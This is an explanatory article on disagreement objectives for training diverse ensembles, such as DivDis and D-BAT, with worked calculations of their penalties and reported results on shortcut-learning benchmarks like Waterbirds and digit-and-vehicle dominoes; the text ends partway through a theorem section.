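# Disagreement objectives for training diverse ensembles

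## Why ensemble members have to be pushed apart

An ensemble is a set of predictors, called members, that learn the same task. Practitioners usually average the members' predictions, which cancels errors that the members do not share. A disagreement objective is a training loss with an extra term that penalizes similarity between members. Its main purpose here is to find several different rules that all fit the same labelled data.

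*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates the problem with photographs of cows and camels. In the source data (the labelled training examples), every cow stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A classifier that recognises the animal gets every label right, and so does one that looks only at the background. Data that several rules fit equally well are underspecified. The example also shows complete correlation, in which an unintended feature, here the background, predicts every source label. A photograph of a cow in the desert would be a conflict input, meaning an input on which two rules that both fit the source data give different labels. The source data contain no such photograph, so both rules have the same training loss.

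Medical imaging provides a less artificial example. Many chest X-rays of patients with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. Lee and colleagues describe how a classifier can learn to detect the drain, which makes it less accurate on patients who have not yet been treated.

The same ambiguity matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. A system may learn an unintended goal that fits its training data as well as the intended one does, and the difference may appear only in situations that training did not cover.

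### Simplicity bias

When several features predict the label, networks trained by gradient descent tend to use the easiest one and ignore the others. This tendency is called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) defines a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature alone. By this measure, a feature that separates the classes with one straight cut is simpler than one on which the classes alternate in five bands.

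In one test on synthetic data built from such features, a single linear feature and 249 banded features each predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling all 249 banded features left the trained network's ranking of the examples perfect, but scrambling the linear feature reduced it to chance. The bias toward the easy linear feature persisted even when Shah and colleagues added noise that limited that feature's accuracy to 95% and left the banded features perfect. The networks stayed at about 95%, although the same architectures reached 100% once the linear feature was removed.

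Ensemble members have to be pushed apart partly because of how gradients behave. Once a network classifies an example correctly and confidently, that example contributes almost nothing to further updates, so a network that has learned to recognize cows by the grass around them gets little gradient for learning the animal's shape.

### Why different random seeds do not help

The obvious remedy is to train many networks from different random starting weights and hope that some find the harder rule. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues tested this in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021), using images made of four blocks: a handwritten digit (MNIST), a house number (SVHN), an item of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and a small colour photograph (CIFAR-10). In training, every block predicted the binary label. For testing, they made four sets of images, each with one informative block and three randomised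 ones.

In an experiment repeated five times, 32 networks differed only in their seeds. Their best scores were 99.7% on the digit test and 50.0%, 51.2% and 50.1% on the other three tests, where guessing gives 50%. When only one block carried the label in training, the same architecture reached 89.7% on house numbers, 77.4% on clothing and 68.7% on photographs, so the harder blocks were learnable. Ordinary regularisation helped little. Dropout, the most effective of the four regularisers compared, raised the three failing scores to at most 55%.

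A later proof in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives one reason for the uniformity. It covers two-layer networks trained on inputs with *d* binary coordinates. The true label depends on whether two of the coordinates differ, which no linear rule can capture. A third coordinate matches the label except on a small fraction λ of examples. The network learns the third coordinate first, and exponentially fast. It soon classifies most examples with a wide margin, which slows all further learning and keeps the true rule suppressed. If λ shrinks faster than 1/log *d*, accuracy tends to 1 on examples where the shortcut works and to 0 where it fails. The theorem holds with a probability that approaches 1 as *d* grows, taken over both the training batches and the initial weights, so a fresh seed almost always leads to the same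 rule. The theorem does not apply when λ is constant, and the paper gives preliminary evidence that the network then eventually learns the true rule alongside the shortcut.

Varying the random seed can be enough to make an ensemble useful. Shah and colleagues found that plain ensembles help to some extent when a dataset contains several equally simple features, because the combined prediction then draws on more than one of them. At larger scale, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) compared ten independently trained image networks with a single network four times as wide. A linear classifier on the ten networks' features reached 29.8% on a related task outside the training distribution, against 25.1% for the wide network. In language modelling, none of the diversity losses in the thesis clearly beat a random ensemble. The case against relying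 on seeds is therefore strongest where one feature is much easier than the rest and predicts nearly every label. Early disagreement methods were built for that situation, and results from it may not carry over to large models trained on varied data.

### Near-optimal sets

Lee and colleagues describe what the source data leave open as a set of functions. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the predictors that a given architecture can represent, and let $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ be the expected loss of predictor $f$ on the source distribution $p$. The near-optimal set at level ε is

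$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon}=\{f\in\mathcal{F} : \mathcal{L}_p(f)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

For small ε, any two functions in this set make nearly identical predictions on source inputs, including held-out ones. More photographs of cows on grass do not usefully shrink the set. When background and label are completely correlated, the background classifier belongs to the set even at ε = 0. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a related result for methods that train on several environments and look for features whose relation to the label stays constant. If the spurious correlation does not vary distinguishably between the environments, those features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data.

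The near-optimal set is far too large to search, since two functions count as different if they differ on any possible input. Lee and colleagues reduce it with a set of unlabeled inputs, usually from another distribution. They treat two near-optimal functions as equivalent if both give the same prediction on every input in this set. This leaves a finite number of prediction patterns. With two classes and *n* unlabeled inputs, there are at most 2ⁿ patterns, and usually far fewer are compatible with low source loss.

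How well the reduction works depends on the unlabeled set. If that set also contains only cows on grass and camels on sand, the animal rule and the background rule give the same pattern and count as one function. Adding a single photograph of a cow in the desert separates them. The conflict share, the fraction of the unlabeled set made up of conflict inputs, therefore matters a great deal when comparing methods. The dependence on unlabeled data also underlies Yunis's practical objection that methods of this kind use information about a particular test distribution, which the developer may not have in advance.

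### The shared objective

Most of the methods minimise some version of the same quantity. For members $f_1,\dots,f_M$ it is

$$\sum_{i}\mathcal{L}_{\text{source}}(f_i)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{i<j}P(f_i,f_j).$$

The first sum adds up each member's ordinary loss on the source labels. $P$ is a penalty that grows as two members become more alike, and λ is now the diversity weight, which sets how much the penalty counts relative to the source loss. With λ = 0, the formula describes an ordinary ensemble. Some papers, such as *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024), average over members instead of summing, and some train the members one after another, but the trade-off is the same.

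The methods differ in what the penalty compares and at which inputs, and these two choices depend on each other. A penalty on equal outputs at source inputs would work against the first sum, which requires all members to output the same labels there. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) traces a long-standing conflict between accuracy and diversity in ensemble research to definitions of diversity based on members' errors. DivDis, from Lee and colleagues, and D-BAT, from Pagliardini and colleagues, avoid this conflict by comparing outputs on the unlabeled set. DivDis penalises mutual information between members' predictions, and D-BAT penalises agreement. Teney and colleagues avoid the conflict at the source inputs by penalising the alignment of input gradients, which are the derivatives of each member's output with respect to the features it receives.

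The inputs on which members disagree can also be made from the training data. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) applies the objective to satellite and aerial imagery by blurring each training image with probability 0.3. The ensemble members are heads, which are predictors that share all layers but the last. They learn the labels of the clean images and disagree on the blurred ones.

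### Three datasets

Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds, labeled "waterbird" or "landbird", on water or land backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, which leaves two small groups with the opposite pairing. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the test subgroup where the model does worst, because a model that classifies by background can score well on average and still fail on the small groups. Lee and colleagues also made a harder version, Waterbirds-CC, by removing the small groups from the source data so that the background always matches the label. On this version, a plain two-member ensemble reached 34.8% worst-group accuracy and DivDis reached 82.4%. These results are not comparable with those on the original Waterbirds, whose source data include some labeled examples from the small groups.

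The "dominoes" are images in two parts. Shah and colleagues introduced the best-known version by stacking an MNIST digit on a CIFAR-10 photograph, with a zero always accompanying a car and a one always accompanying a truck. A standard network can reach 95.4% from the photographs alone, yet the networks trained on the stacked images ignored them. Pagliardini and colleagues use this version and another with coats and dresses from Fashion-MNIST in place of the vehicles. At test time the digit is random and the other part determines the label. Half of the test images are then conflict inputs, so a member that uses only the digit should score 50%. Ordinary training scored 50.0% with the vehicles and 52.9% with the clothes. Because the shortcut is known and the halves can be recombined freely, researchers can use dominoes to test which rule a member has learned.

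Camelyon17 is a medical dataset for detecting tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. The version that Lee and colleagues use has 455,954 labelled source images and 600,030 unlabelled images, and the test images come from a hospital absent from the source data. A higher score shows that a member transfers better to the new hospital. Because the dataset has no deliberately planted shortcut, the score does not identify the feature responsible, whereas a score on dominoes can.

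### Choosing the best member

Training with a disagreement objective produces several members, and at most some of them follow the intended rule. Averaging them can bring back the unwanted rule, so papers usually report the accuracy of the best member. Identifying that member requires information beyond the source labels. A validation set from the source distribution cannot identify it, because all members should score well there.

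Teney and colleagues report the mean accuracy of the members, the accuracy of their combined prediction, and the accuracy of the best member as judged on the test data, known as oracle selection. They defend the oracle figure as what an ideal selection procedure would achieve, which separates whether a good member exists from how to find it. Oracle selection does inflate the score of any large collection. On a dataset of photographs of six activities with misleading backgrounds, 64 networks trained without the penalty averaged 62.0%, and the best reached 64.9%. With the penalty, the average was 64.4% and the best reached 67.1%. The relevant gain is the 2.2 points between the two best members. Comparing 67.1% with the unpenalised average of 62.0% would more than double it. To check that such winners are not flukes, the researchers also took the members that did best on one image collection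 and tested them on another, where the member chosen from the penalised group kept its advantage.

Choosing among the members can take few new labels when they follow different rules. Lee and colleagues rank the unlabeled inputs by how far the heads' predictions differ, obtain true labels for the top few, and keep the head that is most accurate on them. They normally use 16 labels for two heads, but one was enough on the digit-and-vehicle images. A person can sometimes choose without any new labels by looking at heat maps of the image regions that each head uses. Pagliardini and colleagues keep whichever of two models has the higher validation accuracy. Under complete correlation, this comparison is informative only if the validation set contains conflict inputs.

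Extra labels cannot help select a good rule if no ensemble member has learned one. When Lee and colleagues applied their selection step to the plain two-member ensemble on Waterbirds-CC, worst-group accuracy rose only from 34.8% to 36.0%, because neither member had learned a much better rule.

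## The mutual-information penalty of DivDis

Lee and colleagues designed DivDis to produce, during training, at least one good rule for the selection step to find. It trains a single network with several heads, requiring every head to fit the source labels and penalising statistical dependence between the heads' predictions on the unlabeled set. If the penalty reaches zero, knowing one head's prediction for an unlabeled photograph doesn't help to guess another's.

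### One training step

An extra head needs only a new last layer, which adds few parameters. In one small network that Lee and colleagues used, going from two heads to four raised the total from 3,428 to 3,496. Most of their experiments use two heads.

Each training step draws one batch of labelled source inputs and one batch of unlabeled inputs and passes both through the network. On the source batch, every head incurs the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which is low when the head gives the correct label a high probability. The unlabeled batch supplies two further terms, and the gradient of the weighted sum updates the heads and the shared layers together. The second batch roughly doubles the time and memory that a step needs. The full objective is

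$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{source}}(f_i)\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)\;+\;\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is head *i*'s prediction on a random unlabeled input, and λ₁ is the diversity weight. The last sum is a label-balance term, which keeps each head's average prediction close to a label distribution $p(y)$ that the developer chooses. The middle sum contains the mutual information of each pair of heads:

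$$I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)}.$$

The joint distribution $p(a,b)$ gives the frequency with which head *i* predicts label *a* while head *j* predicts label *b*. The marginals $p_i(a)$ and $p_j(b)$ give each head's label frequencies, and their product is what the joint distribution would be if the heads were independent. The formula is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the joint distribution and this product. KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another, and it is zero only when they are identical.

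The heads output probabilities, so the program estimates these frequencies from a batch. For each unlabeled input, it multiplies every entry of one head's probability vector by every entry of the other's. This outer product is a table with one cell for each pair of labels. The average of the tables over the batch estimates the joint distribution, and the average of each head's vectors estimates its marginal. The code that Lee and colleagues print does this for all pairs of heads at once, then averages over a square grid of head pairs in which only the entries above the diagonal are filled. With two heads, it therefore returns a quarter of the mutual information, which matters when comparing diversity weights between implementations.

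Lee and colleagues set both weights to 10 for their toy problem and for the images of digits and vehicles. On the original Waterbirds data, they tried values of λ₁ from 1 to 1,000 and of λ₂ from 0.1 to 100. Settings with high accuracy on held-out source data also tended to have high worst-group accuracy on the target data, so they conclude that labelled source data are enough for tuning. However, that experiment did not involve complete correlation, where source accuracy may be a poorer guide.

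### A calculation on four photographs

Suppose the unlabeled batch contains a cow on grass, a cow on sand, a camel on grass and a camel on sand. Head 1 predicts from the background with full confidence, so its predictions are cow, camel, cow, camel. Head 2 predicts from the animal, so its predictions are cow, cow, camel, camel. Each of the four possible pairs of labels occurs once, so every cell of the joint table is ¼. Each head predicts "cow" half the time, so the product of the marginals is ½ × ½ = ¼ in every cell. The logarithms are therefore all zero, which makes the penalty zero.

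If head 2 also follows the background, only the pairs cow–cow and camel–camel occur, each with frequency ½, while independence would still predict ¼ for each. The mutual information is 2 × ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit, the maximum for two labels. The table gives this and other cases, with the inputs in the order above and $p(y)$ set to one half for each label.

| Head 2 | Its probability of "cow" | Mutual information with head 1 (bits) | Label-balance term (bits) |
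|---|---|---|---|
| Background rule | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Background rule, except for the cow on sand | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Animal rule | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Cow" for every input | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% for every input | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 0 | 0 |

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) points out that minimising mutual information in a problem like this gives a second head that agrees with the first on exactly half of the unlabeled inputs. Two heads that contradict each other on every input share a full bit of information, just as two identical heads do, because either prediction determines the other.

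The penalty also depends on the heads' confidence. If both heads follow the background but give their predicted label only 90% probability, the averaged table has 0.41 in each agreeing cell and 0.09 in each disagreeing cell. The mutual information falls to 0.32 bits, although the heads still follow the same rule. The estimator treats each head's label as a random draw from its probabilities, and the added randomness lowers the measured dependence.

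### Heads that ignore the input

A head that labels every unlabeled input "cow" has zero mutual information with any other head, because its output is constant. Such a head can still score well on the source data if the network can distinguish source inputs from unlabeled ones. Lee and colleagues added the label-balance term to prevent this collapse. When $p(y)$ assigns equal probability to cows and camels, the term equals one bit for this head.

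The developer has to choose $p(y)$ without seeing the labels of the unlabeled set. Lee and colleagues suggest using the label distribution of the source data if the two sets are likely to be similar. A poor choice penalises the correct rule. If only a tenth of the unlabeled photographs show cows and $p(y)$ is one half, a perfect classifier incurs a penalty of 0.53 bits. In the experiments, DivDis was fairly tolerant of such errors. On the original Waterbirds data, setting one class's expected share to 0.1 still gave a worst-group accuracy close to 80%.

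A different constant head escapes both terms. The following argument is a derivation from the two formulas, not a result that Lee and colleagues published. Suppose that head *j* outputs the same probability vector $q$ for all *n* unlabeled inputs. The estimated joint table is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}p_i(x)\,q^{\top}=\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}p_i(x)\Big)q^{\top}.$$

The right-hand side is the product of the two marginals, so the mutual information is zero whatever head *i* predicts. If $q$ equals $p(y)$, the label-balance term is also zero. With two equally common classes, this head gives each class a probability of 50% on every input. The label-balance term therefore excludes the head that always predicts one label but allows one that outputs $p(y)$ for every input, which makes no usable prediction.

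Only the source loss discourages the flat head, and only to the extent that the unlabeled inputs resemble the source inputs. In the batch of four photographs, the cow on grass and the camel on sand look like training examples, so a head that fits the source labels has to be confident about them. If that head outputs 50% on the two conflict inputs, it shares 0.19 bits with the background head. The objective still favours the animal rule, which shares none. But if the unlabeled set contains only cows on sand and camels on grass, a sufficiently flexible head can output 50% on all of them without raising its source loss. A developer can detect this from each head's average confidence on the unlabeled set.

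### Results with and without label balance

Lee and colleagues tested the label-balance term on six tasks with complete correlation. In MultiNLI-CC, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In its source data, negation words such as "never" always accompany contradictions. The four CelebA-CC tasks use photographs of celebrities. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

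| Task (label / irrelevant attribute) | Without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC (bird / background) | 77.5 ± 4.7 | 82.4 ± 1.9 |
| MultiNLI-CC (relation / negation words) | 67.6 ± 4.0 | 71.5 ± 2.5 |
| CelebA-CC-1 (open mouth / lipstick) | 85.9 ± 1.0 | 85.6 ± 1.1 |
| CelebA-CC-2 (attractive / smiling) | 69.3 ± 1.9 | 68.5 ± 1.7 |
| CelebA-CC-3 (wavy hair / high cheekbones) | 62.0 ± 2.6 | 67.1 ± 1.9 |
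| CelebA-CC-4 (heavy makeup / big lips) | 67.4 ± 1.8 | 73.5 ± 2.6 |

The penalty added four to six points of worst-group accuracy on four tasks and nothing on the other two. The reported ranges overlap on Waterbirds-CC and MultiNLI-CC, so the evidence there is weaker than the averages suggest. Average accuracy changed by at most 1.1 points on any task, so the benefit was mainly to the worst group.

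Without the mutual-information term, the heads probably did not usually collapse completely. A head that gives every input the same label gets 0% on the groups with the other label, and the second head could still rely on the background. Selecting the better of two such heads could not have produced 77.5% on Waterbirds-CC. The term seems to have corrected milder imbalances instead.

DivDis did not win every comparison. On the wavy-hair task, ordinary training reached 71.9%, above DivDis with or without the label-balance term.

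### Twenty heads on a toy problem

Lee and colleagues tested which rules the penalty produces on points in a square centred on the origin. In the source data, one class fills the upper-left quarter and the other the lower-right quarter, so either coordinate alone predicts the label. The unlabeled points cover the whole square, and the true label depends only on the horizontal coordinate.

With two heads, the source loss fell for about the first 100 iterations while the mutual information rose, because both heads were learning similar boundaries. The mutual information then fell, and the boundaries moved apart until each head relied on a different coordinate. Lee and colleagues repeated the test with noise in the horizontal coordinate, which made the true boundary slightly wrong on the source data and therefore harder to learn. One head still learned the true boundary, although simplicity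 bias favours the other coordinate.

They then trained 20 linear heads, whose boundaries fanned out over the whole range of lines that fit the source data, including the diagonal that treats both coordinates equally. This is partly because, if the points are spread evenly over the square, two lines through its centre give independent predictions only when they are at right angles. Twenty heads therefore cannot all be independent of one another, and the penalty can only spread them out. In a version with three input coordinates, independently trained models each used a roughly equal mixture of all three, while the DivDis heads came much closer to using one coordinate each.

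Lee and colleagues take the 20-head result as a sign that enough heads can cover the near-optimal set. But a single angle describes each rule in this toy problem, and the set of rules that fit an image dataset is much larger. Benoit and colleagues found no comparable benefit on images. On Waterbirds-CC, using the second-best pretrained network for DivDis, they measured a worst-group accuracy of 49.4% with two heads, 51.7% with three, 49.6% with four and 48.4% with five. Adding heads did not close the gap to the best network. In tests with up to 64 heads, accuracy fell as the number of heads grew.

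### How much correlation the source data contain

Lee and colleagues used dominoes that pair a digit with a vehicle and varied how often the two parts matched in the source data, but kept them uncorrelated in the unlabeled images. They compared DivDis with ordinary training and with two methods for reducing reliance on spurious features, Group DRO and JTT. Group DRO gives more weight to the groups on which a model does worst, and JTT to examples that an earlier model got wrong.

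When digit and vehicle matched in every source image, the three other methods reached about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, while DivDis exceeded 75%. Reweighting cannot help here because the source data contain no image on which the digit rule fails. Heat maps of a source image showed that one DivDis head used the digit and the other used the vehicle, although both predicted the same label. The methods' accuracies became similar as Lee and colleagues added more images with freely paired digits and vehicles to the source data.

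DivDis produced a modest shift in the intended direction on the pneumothorax X-rays, where the correlation arises naturally and is incomplete. Lee and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. It rose from 0.717 with ordinary training to 0.737 with DivDis for patients without a chest drain, and went from 0.904 to 0.902 for patients with one. The result also depended on an unlabeled set that they had balanced so that half of its images showed a drain, which requires knowing about the shortcut beforehand.

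### Mutual information given the label

The DivDis penalty discourages two heads from both being right on the whole unlabeled set. On balanced two-class data, two perfect classifiers always agree, so their predictions have one bit of mutual information and incur the maximum penalty. DivDis can accept this because it needs only one good head and discards the rest, whereas an ensemble that averages its members' predictions needs all of them to be accurate.

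Rame and Cord (2021), in *DICE*, address that second purpose with conditional mutual information. For two members' features $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ and the true label $Y$, it is

$$I(Z_1;Z_2\mid Y)=\sum_y p(y)\,I(Z_1;Z_2\mid Y=y).$$

The formula measures dependence within each class and averages the results. Two perfect classifiers both predict "cow" for every photograph of a cow, so their predictions don't vary within that class and their conditional mutual information is zero. Members can therefore agree on the right label without penalty, but the penalty still applies if they share other information, such as a detail of the background.

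DICE applies the penalty to features, the internal vectors from which each member computes its prediction, and uses only labelled training images. Features have too many possible values for a table of frequencies, so Rame and Cord train a separate network, a discriminator, to estimate the dependence. The discriminator receives a class label and a pair of feature vectors, one from each member. Some pairs come from the same image and others from two different images of the same class. If the discriminator can tell these two kinds of pair apart, the members share information beyond the class. The members train at the same time to make the two kinds of pair indistinguishable.

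Rame and Cord also tested the unconditional version on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. At the same diversity, its individual members were less accurate than those of the conditional version. Rame and Cord attribute this to the loss of information about the label. The accuracy of the ensembles differed only slightly. With four members that shared their early layers, it was 77.30% with the unconditional penalty, 77.51% with the conditional one and 76.71% with ordinary training.

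DivDis cannot adopt the conditional penalty directly, because its unlabeled inputs have no labels to condition on. Conditioning on one head's prediction instead would always give zero, because that prediction is then constant. Computing the conditional penalty on source inputs would not help either. All heads that fit the source labels perfectly make constant predictions within each class, so two copies of the background rule would score zero, just like a background head and an animal head. DICE avoids this problem by comparing features, which vary between images of the same class. But under complete correlation, it is still impossible to tell from the labels which of those features predict the label only by coincidence.

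*DIBS* (Sinha, Bharadhwaj and colleagues) likewise uses a discriminator and no separate unlabeled set. Its network has a shared encoder and several heads. Each head first turns the encoder's output into a random latent vector, and an information bottleneck limits how much that vector can retain about the input. A discriminator receives pairs of latent vectors, and training pushes the heads to make pairs from different heads distinguishable and pairs from the same head indistinguishable. The method improved accuracy on shifted data. When networks trained on centred handwritten digits were tested on digits moved by up to ten pixels, they scored 41.4%, against 37.8% for a randomly initialised ensemble.

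Rame and Cord consider this objective close to their own unconditional version, but one difference matters for finding new rules. Two latent vectors can be easy to distinguish and still carry the same information, for example when one is a mirror image of the other, and mutual information would detect that duplication.

### Errors from small batches

DivDis estimates the mutual information between heads over the whole unlabeled set from one batch at a time. With a batch of one, the estimate is always zero, because the joint table is a single outer product, which equals the product of the marginals even if the heads are identical.

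Slightly larger batches produce the opposite error. Suppose two confident heads each give "cow" and "camel" equally often and are independent. In a batch of four random inputs, some pairs of labels will occur more often than others by chance, and the formula counts this imbalance as dependence. The estimate averages 0.24 bits over all possible batches of four, when the true value is zero. The error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the batch size, to about 0.01 bits with 64 inputs.

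More classes make the problem much worse, because the table has a cell for every pair of labels. With 100 classes there are 10,000 cells, and a batch of 128 confident predictions can fill at most 128 of them. A direct calculation gives an average estimate of about 5 bits for two independent heads, out of a possible 6.6. Most published DivDis tasks have only two classes, so the error is minor for them.

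The error also depends on the heads' confidence. In the two-class case, lowering both heads from 100% to 90% confidence cuts the chance dependence by more than half once the batch is reasonably large. Small batches thus add a further push toward 50% confidence, the flat solution that the label-balance term permits. Lee and colleagues suggest smaller batches to reduce the resources DivDis needs, but smaller batches also make the penalty less reliable.

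DICE partly avoids the limits of a single batch because its discriminator keeps learning across steps. DICE still needs two images of the same class to form a comparison pair, and with 100 classes, a batch of 128 contains an average of only 1.28 images per class. Rame and Cord therefore store features from earlier batches. They also acknowledge that neural estimates of mutual information are loose approximations.

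Another way around the problem is to measure disagreement on each input separately. The satellite-image method in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* does this by maximising the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence on each blurred image. This divergence is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the heads' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Two heads that both output 50% score zero, the worst possible value, so the heads have no incentive to all make flat predictions. With two heads and two classes, the best possible score requires the heads to contradict each other confidently on every blurred image, even if a useful second rule would agree with the first on some of them.

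## The agreement penalty of D-BAT

D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training) penalises ensemble members for giving the same label to the same unlabeled input. It trains the first model normally, then trains a second to fit the same source labels while disagreeing with the first on the unlabeled set. Pagliardini and colleagues derive the penalty from an upper bound on the first model's error on new data.

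### The bound

Let $f_1$ be the first model and $f^{\text{new}}$ the unknown correct labelling of the new inputs. Let $D(f,g)$ be the fraction of new inputs on which two functions differ, so that $D(f_1,f^{\text{new}})$ is the first model's error. If $\mathcal{H}_{\text{source}}$ contains every function that fits the source labels as well as possible, then

$$D(f_1,f^{\text{new}})\;\le\;\max_{f\in\mathcal{H}_{\text{source}}}D(f_1,f).$$

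The bound assumes that some function is optimal on both distributions. This function labels the new inputs correctly, so its disagreement with $f_1$ equals the error of $f_1$ on those inputs. It also fits the source labels, so it belongs to $\mathcal{H}_{\text{source}}$, and the maximum disagreement over that set is at least as large as the error. Unlike the error, this maximum can be computed without labels for the new inputs.

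In the DivDis example of four photographs, the background rule is wrong on the two conflict inputs. Any function that fits the source data must agree with the background rule on the cow on grass and the camel on sand, so it can disagree with the rule on at most the other two photographs, or 50% of the inputs. This bound equals the background rule's error.

The assumption fails if, for example, two hospitals use different criteria for the same diagnosis and would label the same X-ray differently. If the two distributions have no inputs in common and the models can represent any function, the assumption always holds, but the bound is 100% and therefore useless, because some function fits the source labels and contradicts $f_1$ on every new input. The bound is informative only when something restricts the candidate functions, such as the architecture or training's tendency to find simple rules.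 Pagliardini and colleagues rely on that tendency. They want the second model to learn one of the few simplest rules that fit the source labels, though not necessarily the simplest.

To turn the bound into a training method, they search for the function that reaches the maximum. They minimise agreement instead of maximising disagreement, and replace the strict requirement to fit the source labels with an ordinary loss:

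$$\min_{f_2}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{source}}(f_2)+\alpha\,A(f_1,f_2).$$

Here $A$ is the average agreement penalty on the unlabeled set and α is the diversity weight. The bound limits the first model's error but guarantees nothing about the second model, which is useful only if it disagrees with the first because it relies on another real feature.

Another response to the same worst case is to seek a single model that stays close to every candidate. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes that, on the new inputs, the model's disagreement with each candidate should exceed that candidate's training error by at most a small margin. In the photograph example, the background rule and the animal rule both have zero training error but differ on two of the four photographs. Any single model must disagree with at least one of the rules on at least one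 photograph, so the margin cannot fall below 25%. D-BAT avoids this compromise by keeping the rules in separate models.

### The penalty for two classes

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the two members assign to class 1 on an unlabeled input. If each member's label were an independent random draw from its probabilities, the labels would differ with probability $p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2$. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of this probability:

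$$A=-\log\big[p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2\big].$$

If two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the same class, the probability that their labels differ is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and the penalty is 1.35. If the second member's probability drops to 0.1, the probability of different labels rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20. The penalty tends to infinity as both members become certain of the same class.

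The derivative with respect to the second member's probability is

$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial p_2}=\frac{2p_1-1}{p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2}.$$

The derivative of the penalty with respect to $p_2$ is 3.1 when $p_1$ is 0.9 and $p_2$ is 0.8, so training strongly lowers $p_2$. The derivative is zero whenever $p_1$ is 0.5, because labels drawn from the two members' predictions then differ half the time whatever the second member predicts, and the penalty stays at 0.69. An unlabeled input for which $p_1$ is 0.5 therefore contributes nothing to diversity.

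The D-BAT penalty is 0.69 when the second member outputs 50%, and close to zero when it confidently contradicts a confident first member. D-BAT thus discourages the flat predictions that the DivDis penalty allows. The D-BAT penalty is also an average of one term per input, so small batches make it noisier without biasing it, whereas they do bias an estimate of mutual information.

An earlier method used the same quantity without the logarithm. Zhang and Zhou (2010), in *Exploiting Unlabeled Data to Enhance Ensemble Diversity*, gave each member an output between −1 and 1 and penalised the average product of two members' outputs, $u_1u_2$, on unlabeled data. The probability that labels drawn independently from the two members differ is $(1-u_1u_2)/2$, so lowering the product raises the probability of disagreement. Like D-BAT, their method avoids the conflict between accuracy and diversity by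 measuring diversity on unlabeled data.

They aimed to make the combined prediction more accurate on data of the same kind, not to find a second rule for a new distribution. They tested ensembles of logistic regressions, which are simple linear classifiers, on 25 two-class datasets with 50 random splits each. With 20 members, the penalty on unlabeled data significantly improved accuracy over no penalty on 16 datasets and reduced it on three. Measuring diversity on the labelled inputs instead was significantly worse on 14 datasets and better on three. Most gains were below one percentage point, but one was 12.7 points.

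### More classes and more members

With more than two classes, Pagliardini and colleagues apply the two-class formula by choosing one class and combining all the others into a single alternative. The chosen class can be the top prediction of either the earlier member or the new one. They report that both versions worked well, and they used the new member's top class in their multi-class experiments because that version needs less computation for larger ensembles.

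The two versions treat uncertain members differently. Suppose there are ten classes. The earlier member gives class A a probability of 100%, and the new member disagrees, giving 11% to class B and about 9.9% to each of the others. If A is the chosen class, the penalty is 0.10. If B is the chosen class, the penalty is 2.21, because the new member gives B so little probability. With B chosen, the penalty is low only if the new member disagrees confidently.

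D-BAT averages a new member's penalty over all earlier members. With two classes, if the first two members predict opposite classes with certainty on an input, the third cannot disagree with both. Its penalty is lowest when it gives each class a probability of 50%, so on such inputs the objective favours an undecided third member over one that has learned a third rule.

### Training in sequence

The bound also leads to an objective for training both members together, but Pagliardini and colleagues found joint training unstable. On a two-dimensional toy problem, training in sequence produced two simple decision boundaries, while joint training produced two different but more complex ones and missed the simple boundary that ordinary training finds. This matters because the simplest rule may be the correct one, and the source labels cannot show whether it is.

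The formula suggests a further risk in joint training. If both members output 50% on an input, neither receives a gradient from the penalty. A first model that is trained beforehand and then frozen cannot drift toward 50% to reduce the penalty.

D-BAT members also share no layers, unlike DivDis heads. Pagliardini and colleagues argue that a shared encoder trained on the source data may discard the harder feature, and no head can then recover it. This concern applies most directly to methods that freeze the encoder. DivDis updates its shared layers with the penalty, so they can still learn the harder feature. Separate networks take more computation because each new member needs its own training run.

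### A theorem about colour and shape

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT finds a second feature in a small idealised case. Each object has a colour, a shape and a label, all equal to 0 or 1. In the source data, all three values are 0 for half the objects and 1 for the other half. The first model predicts from colour alone, with certainty. The second model must match the first on the source data and minimise the penalty on the unlabeled set, and as a result it predicts from shape alone.

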